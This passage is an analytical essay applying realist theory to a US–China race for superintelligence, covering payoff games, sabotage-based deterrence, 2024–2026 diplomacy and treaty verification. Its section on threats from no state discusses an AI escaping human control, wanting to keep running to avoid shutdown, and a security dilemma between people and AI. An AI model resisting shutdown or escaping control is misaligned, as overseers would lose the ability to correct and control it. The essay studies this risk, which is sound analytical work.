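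If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12 and everything else stays the same, racing is worth 1 + 11*p*, which is more than the 10*p* from restraint at every value of *p*. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would gain from joint restraint. When the payoff for racing alone is 6, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will hold back is above one in five. When the payoff is 9, that chance must be above one in two. At 10 or more, restraint is never the better choice, however likely the other side is to hold back.

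The disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is largely about whether racing alone is better for a state than joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman think joint restraint is better if the dangers of a race are more than negligible. For a state that wants only to survive, they would be right if joint restraint were perfectly safe, because dominance could not make the state any safer. But under anarchy, restraint is never perfectly safe. A government would still prefer to race if it saw a 20 per cent chance of ruin in racing alone and a 30 per cent chance that an agreement would eventually collapse in its rival's favour.

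Offensive realists will tend to rate the value of dominance high and the safety of any agreement low, and defensive realists will tend to do the reverse. Neither theory contains an estimate of how likely it is that a race would end in war or that engineers would lose control of what they built. Those odds depend on the technology and the other government.

Roussel and colleagues model some of what the small table omits. In their game, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, one side may be ahead, and the outcome depends on the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. Both sides race if that harm is low, especially when they are nearly level, and both pause if it is very high. Between these extremes, the game can produce the trust dilemma or a lopsided case that Katzke and Futerman's symmetrical table cannot show, in which the leader pauses because it fears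 a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

They then argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. (Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.) Their evidence is largely expert statements and opinion polls. But the players in their game are governments, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

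Beliefs also matter because a state in a trust dilemma races only if it expects the other to. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating superintelligence as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims to describe. In the table, such talk lowers *p*. This objection would be strong if the payoff from racing alone were 2, but weak if it were 12, because then both sides would race whatever they said.

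### Preventive attack and deterrence by sabotage

Once a state has a decisive lead, nobody can hold it to its earlier promises, so a rival that fears for its survival has reason to act early. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a remedy in which the United States would instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a replacement AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

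In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attack can create stability. They start from the realist premise that states compete to protect themselves in a system with no central authority. Any state close to sole possession of superintelligence would threaten the others' survival, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. The others would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the AI powers.

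MAIM resembles Waltz's claim that bids for dominance are self-defeating, although under MAIM the threatened state wrecks its rival's project instead of matching it. But MAIM works only while each side's project remains exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend being open about data centres and building them far from cities. Delaney adds that anyone who favours MAIM should not want the very highest level of cybersecurity. Offensive realists would instead expect governments to bury, disperse and guard their most valuable machines, much as the superpowers kept trying to escape nuclear vulnerability.

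Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a rough probability. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a prediction can be unlikely even when each of its steps is more likely than not. His reasons for doubt include the lack of a clear line that would trigger an attack, China's fear of escalation, and its option of copying American advances instead. He adds that if offensive realism describes the United States better, Washington might accept more risk of war for the chance of dominance.

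There are historical precedents on both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but never did. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think that could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

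### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts the premise that advocates of racing and most of their critics share. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, he argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do that, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed practically all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

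A disarming strike would mean finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse against the real target. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would leave a state vulnerable, since a desperate enemy could smuggle bombs into its cities or send them by sea. Fearon notes that Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

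If he is right, even enormous economic growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another. His example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Winning the race would then be worth less, and China would have less reason to attack the winner.

Fearon's most persuasive point is that a leader would need to know in advance that the strike would work. Aschenbrenner gives reasons to think that sensors and drones will improve a great deal, but he does not show how a president could be confident that no warheads would survive, when a handful could destroy several cities. Fearon's appeal to countermeasures is weaker, because they take time to build and Aschenbrenner's scenario allows very little. A lead could also matter a great deal without changing the nuclear balance.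 Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and give the example of a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Fearon replies that a nuclear state could answer coercion over truly vital interests with nuclear threats.

Even a false belief in a decisive lead could start a war. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, argues that leaders' expectations of AI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. Jervis made the same point about Europe in 1914. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach superintelligence first, expecting to steal the results and put them to better use.

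### A threat that comes from no state

Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI could become a danger in its own right. Rendall and colleagues think any analysis that ignores this possibility is "drastically incomplete". They argue that if a superintelligent system escaped human control, it might end up at the top of the new hierarchy, above both Washington and Beijing.

Realists can treat this as one more danger to a state's survival. Nathan Sears argued that because human extinction would end every nation, states' failure to remove threats of extinction contradicts realism. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may rationally tolerate a threat to humanity if removing it would expose the state to a likelier threat from a rival, as in their example of 10 per cent against 20.

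The example works only because it treats subjection to China as no better than extinction. This is a strange assumption, since by Mearsheimer's own account the United States dominates its region, and Canada is still a state. If China would keep control of whatever it built, Washington faces a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it builds and a 20 per cent chance of subjection if it does not. Building is better only if subjection is more than half as bad as extinction. We cannot make this comparison by assuming only that states want to survive, so Roussel and colleagues have to add it to their model by allowing loss of control to be worse than losing the race. Governments may well misjudge it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

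The risk of losing control of AI also undermines the idea that one state's loss is another's gain. An accident in a Chinese laboratory could destroy the United States, so neither country benefits when the other is careless. Offensive realists can accept cooperation to prevent accidents, since helping a rival avoid one need not make it stronger. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety research is harder to justify, because methods that make a system more controllable may also make it more useful.

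Mearsheimer's reasoning can also apply to a superintelligent AI system. Such a system might be able to do great harm, its intentions would be uncertain, and it would probably want to keep running, since being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between people and AI, in which each fears the other and may want to strike first even though both would rather cooperate. A consistent offensive realist would plan for the worst from both China and such a system. Aschenbrenner plans for the worst from China but calls the risks of AI "manageable".

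The realist remedy for a power that grows too strong is balancing, which here would mean the United States and China allying against a superintelligent AI. States normally balance against power that already exists, and they can wait a while to do so because armies take years to build and use. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. The two governments would therefore have to ally against a power that did not yet exist, while each suspected the other of trying to build it.

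## US–China talks on AI and the problem of reading intentions

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024. Their agreements so far contain almost nothing that either government could check.

### The talks from 2024 to 2026

US and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that official contact on AI safety then lapsed for about two years. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) still called the long-term prospects for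 cooperation promising.

Shortly before Xi came to Washington in late September, officials held an AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The summit produced a standing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but China's own list of outcomes, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still used the term "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had made clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other, although some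 people likened it to the Cold War "red telephone".

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a longer quotation in Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military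 AI*, he added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Unlike the shorter version, this could permit autonomous action in minor operations.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

### What the agreements reveal

Mearsheimer and Glaser published opposing views of such agreements in the Winter 1994/95 issue of *International Security*. Mearsheimer's "The False Promise of International Institutions" argues that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. States do cooperate, but they worry about being cheated and about the other side gaining more, especially where weapons are concerned. He would therefore expect the two governments to agree where they give up nothing and to keep competing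 over everything else. Glaser's article, subtitled "Cooperation as Self-Help", argues that a state looking after its own safety may do better by accepting limits than by racing, provided it can check compliance. Accepting limits can also be a costly signal.

A useful test of the US–China talks on AI is whether a state determined to dominate would have agreed to each step just as readily.

| Step | Why a state seeking dominance could agree | What would make it a costly signal |
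|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch (2024) | Automating launch would bring it little power, and nobody can check | Letting the other side examine command systems |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Talk is nearly free and may reveal what the rival fears | Sharing results of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Incident channel (2026) | It helps in an accident, and each side chooses what to report | A duty to report any loss of control quickly, which would expose capabilities and weak points |
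| Humans in military decisions (2026) | Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, and nobody can check it | Giving up particular autonomous weapons in a way the other side could confirm |

The nuclear statement comes closest to a sacrifice. Rendall and colleagues point out that automated launch might appeal to a weaker nuclear power that is losing ground, and that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system known as "dead hand". China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it may have given up slightly more by making the statement. But a government could make the statement and build such a system anyway.

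A state seeking dominance would also have been willing to take these steps, so they are weak evidence of either government's aims. Bessent said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". The competition continued, with Washington tightening its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

Mearsheimer would expect all this, but it is not evidence against Glaser. He predicts restraint only where states can verify it, and the two governments have not yet tried to set up any verification. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The groups could help in this way even if neither government learns anything about the other's motives, because a phone line can prevent a war between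 two states that both want to dominate.

### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the United States should not seek limits at all. They say China favours international rules partly because it intends to break them, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey. They add that China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

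They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign with no visible change in anyone's inventory. (According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of the authors.) Their historical examples are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties. They also warn that international schemes can spread what they are supposed to contain. Some of the technology shared and staff trained under Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme ended up in nuclear weapons projects.

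Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China inputs such as chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs will have a half-life of five to ten years.

Parts of this reasoning are offensive realist, such as the claim that states will undermine any rule that stops them from improving their relative position. But the argument depends mainly on what the Chinese Communist Party wants. Dodge and Hochberg describe China as what Glaser calls a greedy state, and if they are right, Glaser would also advise competing.

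Their best example, the Treaty of Versailles, was a failure of enforcement more than of detection. The other powers knew Germany was rearming and did nothing. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a future US president found it convenient to overlook Chinese cheating.

Their argument that China gains because it is behind holds only if China cheats. If both sides complied, a freeze would preserve the American lead, which some people in Beijing fear. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Commentators on each side thus suspect that a deal would favour the other, although they cannot both be right about the same terms.

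Denial, the proposed alternative, also depends on monitoring. Dodge and Hochberg concede that the present controls leak. Singapore has charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States cannot tell where chips go, both denial and arms control will fail. Denial is still easier, because it relies on companies in friendly countries and does not need China's consent. Arms control would require inspectors to learn what Chinese data centres were doing.

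### Verification and its price

By contrast, Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would be so dangerous that even imperfect checks could sustain an agreement.

A small extension of their game shows how much inspection could help. Suppose joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and racing alone is worth 12, so each side races whatever the other does. Now suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d*, early enough for the other side to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on a state that keeps its word is then worth 12(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, or 12 − 11*d*. This falls below 10 once *d* exceeds 2/11, about 18 per cent. On these numbers, inspectors who caught only one cheater in five would still make cheating unattractive.

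The detection rate a treaty needs depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 100, inspectors would have to catch about 91 per cent of cheats, and catch them in time. Aschenbrenner thinks a state could break out of a treaty and gain a decisive lead within months. If so, an inspection that found the violation after a year would be useless. Punishment is easier to carry out than it was at Versailles, because a state that catches its rival cheating has only to resume its own programme, which it would want to do anyway.

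Katzke and Futerman recognise a trade-off in verification: the openness that reassures a rival also exposes secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control in general, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the state being monitored.

The nuclear test ban is a good example. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban differed over how many inspections each country would allow on its territory every year (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three, because the Soviet leadership regarded inspectors as spies. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but did not restrict underground testing.

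The trade-off between verification and security may be worse for AI. An inspector cannot leave with a missile, but one with full access to a data centre might be able to copy the model. A list of data centres would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. Inspectors could limit themselves to counting chips or measuring electricity use, which exposes fewer secrets but cannot show what the machines are computing.

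Such checks may also work only for a time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, though they add that advanced AI might help monitor agreements. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which could succeed even if the other proposals fail and would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

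### Would anyone recognise a superintelligence project?

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell from civilian AI, but Kot finds China's civilian and military technology hard to separate. Both rely on Jervis's idea of distinguishability but seem to reach opposite conclusions about the same industry.

Kot's argument and Katzke and Futerman's can both be right because they are about identifying different things. Kot asks whether a particular company will use its chips for civilian or military purposes. That depends on who controls the company and who its customers are, which outsiders can rarely establish. Katzke and Futerman are concerned with one enormous effort, which would need so many chips and so much electricity that an observer might notice its size without knowing its purpose.

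However, private companies already build on this scale for commercial reasons. A secret government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would look different from a company's chatbot business, but a company that happened to reach superintelligence by training ever larger models for paying customers would look like an ordinary chatbot business. Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore most convincing for a kind of project that neither country is known to have started.

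An agreement could avoid the problem of reading intentions by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would no longer have to decide whether a model was civilian, so the ambiguity Kot describes would matter less. But the limit would also apply to medical and commercial AI, and both governments want the economic growth they expect from it. They would therefore give up more under a verifiable AI agreement than under one on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

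Past treaties fit this pattern. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered objects that inspectors could count, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 of them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system and covered research that looks much like medical research, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. An AI agreement based on chips and electricity would have a better chance of working like the missile treaty than one based on promises about purpose, which would resemble the biological convention.

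### Is China racing?

Much of the American case for racing assumes that China is already racing, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe the story, but others may be exaggerating. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have both inside knowledge and an interest in competitive policies.

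Chinese officials present China as the country that wants rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and at the September 2026 summit Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. Such statements are weak evidence of China's intentions, because a state that was racing would also have reason to make them. They are also inconsistent. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing has called some warnings about AI "fearmongering" and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

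China's actions are more informative. It turned away most of the Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed, which a government would be very unlikely to do if it expected the next two or three years to decide the world's future. Chinese laboratories have also released strong models for anyone to download, whereas a state seeking a decisive military advantage would normally keep its best work secret. Neither fact is conclusive, because refusing American chips also makes sense in a long race for self-sufficiency, and a country that is behind loses less by publishing. Dodge and Hochberg think the free models also serve to damage American companies' business.

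There is evidence on the other side. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Dodge and Hochberg recount Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool against about thirty targets, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, though only about four intrusions succeeded. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

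If the memo is accurate, the theft shows that China wants to keep up, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Copying is an unlikely way to overtake a rival. Overall, the evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI, both as an industry and as an instrument of power, but without the kind of crash programme that Aschenbrenner feared. This judgement rests on public information, and a government with a secret programme would try to make that information look much the same.

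Whether China is racing is also a separate question from what it wants. In *Fear Factor* (2024), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Charles Glaser writes that the standard advice for a country facing a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening its own military advantages, communicating its resolve and trying to weaken its opponent. If the other state is merely insecure, the security dilemma makes the choice harder, because measures that would restrain a greedy China could frighten an insecure one into acting as a greedy state would.

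An insecure state may race out of fear, and a greedy state may hold back because it expects to lose. To tell them apart, an observer needs evidence that fear cannot explain. AI policy offers few examples, since a frightened state might also steal models, subsidise chips and spy on a stronger rival. China's intentions towards Taiwan may be more revealing, and Dodge and Hochberg list planning for an invasion among their reasons for thinking Chinese and American aims incompatible. But China could want Taiwan without wanting to dominate the world, so even this would not show what it would do with superintelligence.

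Officials in Beijing have the same difficulty reading the United States. An American president has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and his government has restricted China's access to chips. Dodge and Hochberg openly recommend "technical overmatch and escalation dominance". A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude from this that the United States is greedy, even if most Americans who favour these policies are worried about their own safety.

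An offensive realist would not need to settle any of this, because intentions can change, and Xi's successor may want things that Xi does not. China's restraint may also last only as long as it is weak. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the type of risk that worries American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". If China caught up, it might find racing more attractive, and Mearsheimer expects a great power that cannot yet win to wait.

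This reply is strongest over several decades. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the current Chinese leadership's aims matter much more than its successors', and evidence about them is worth collecting. But a short timetable leaves less time to notice a change of course. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could start one by persuading Beijing that it has no choice but to join.
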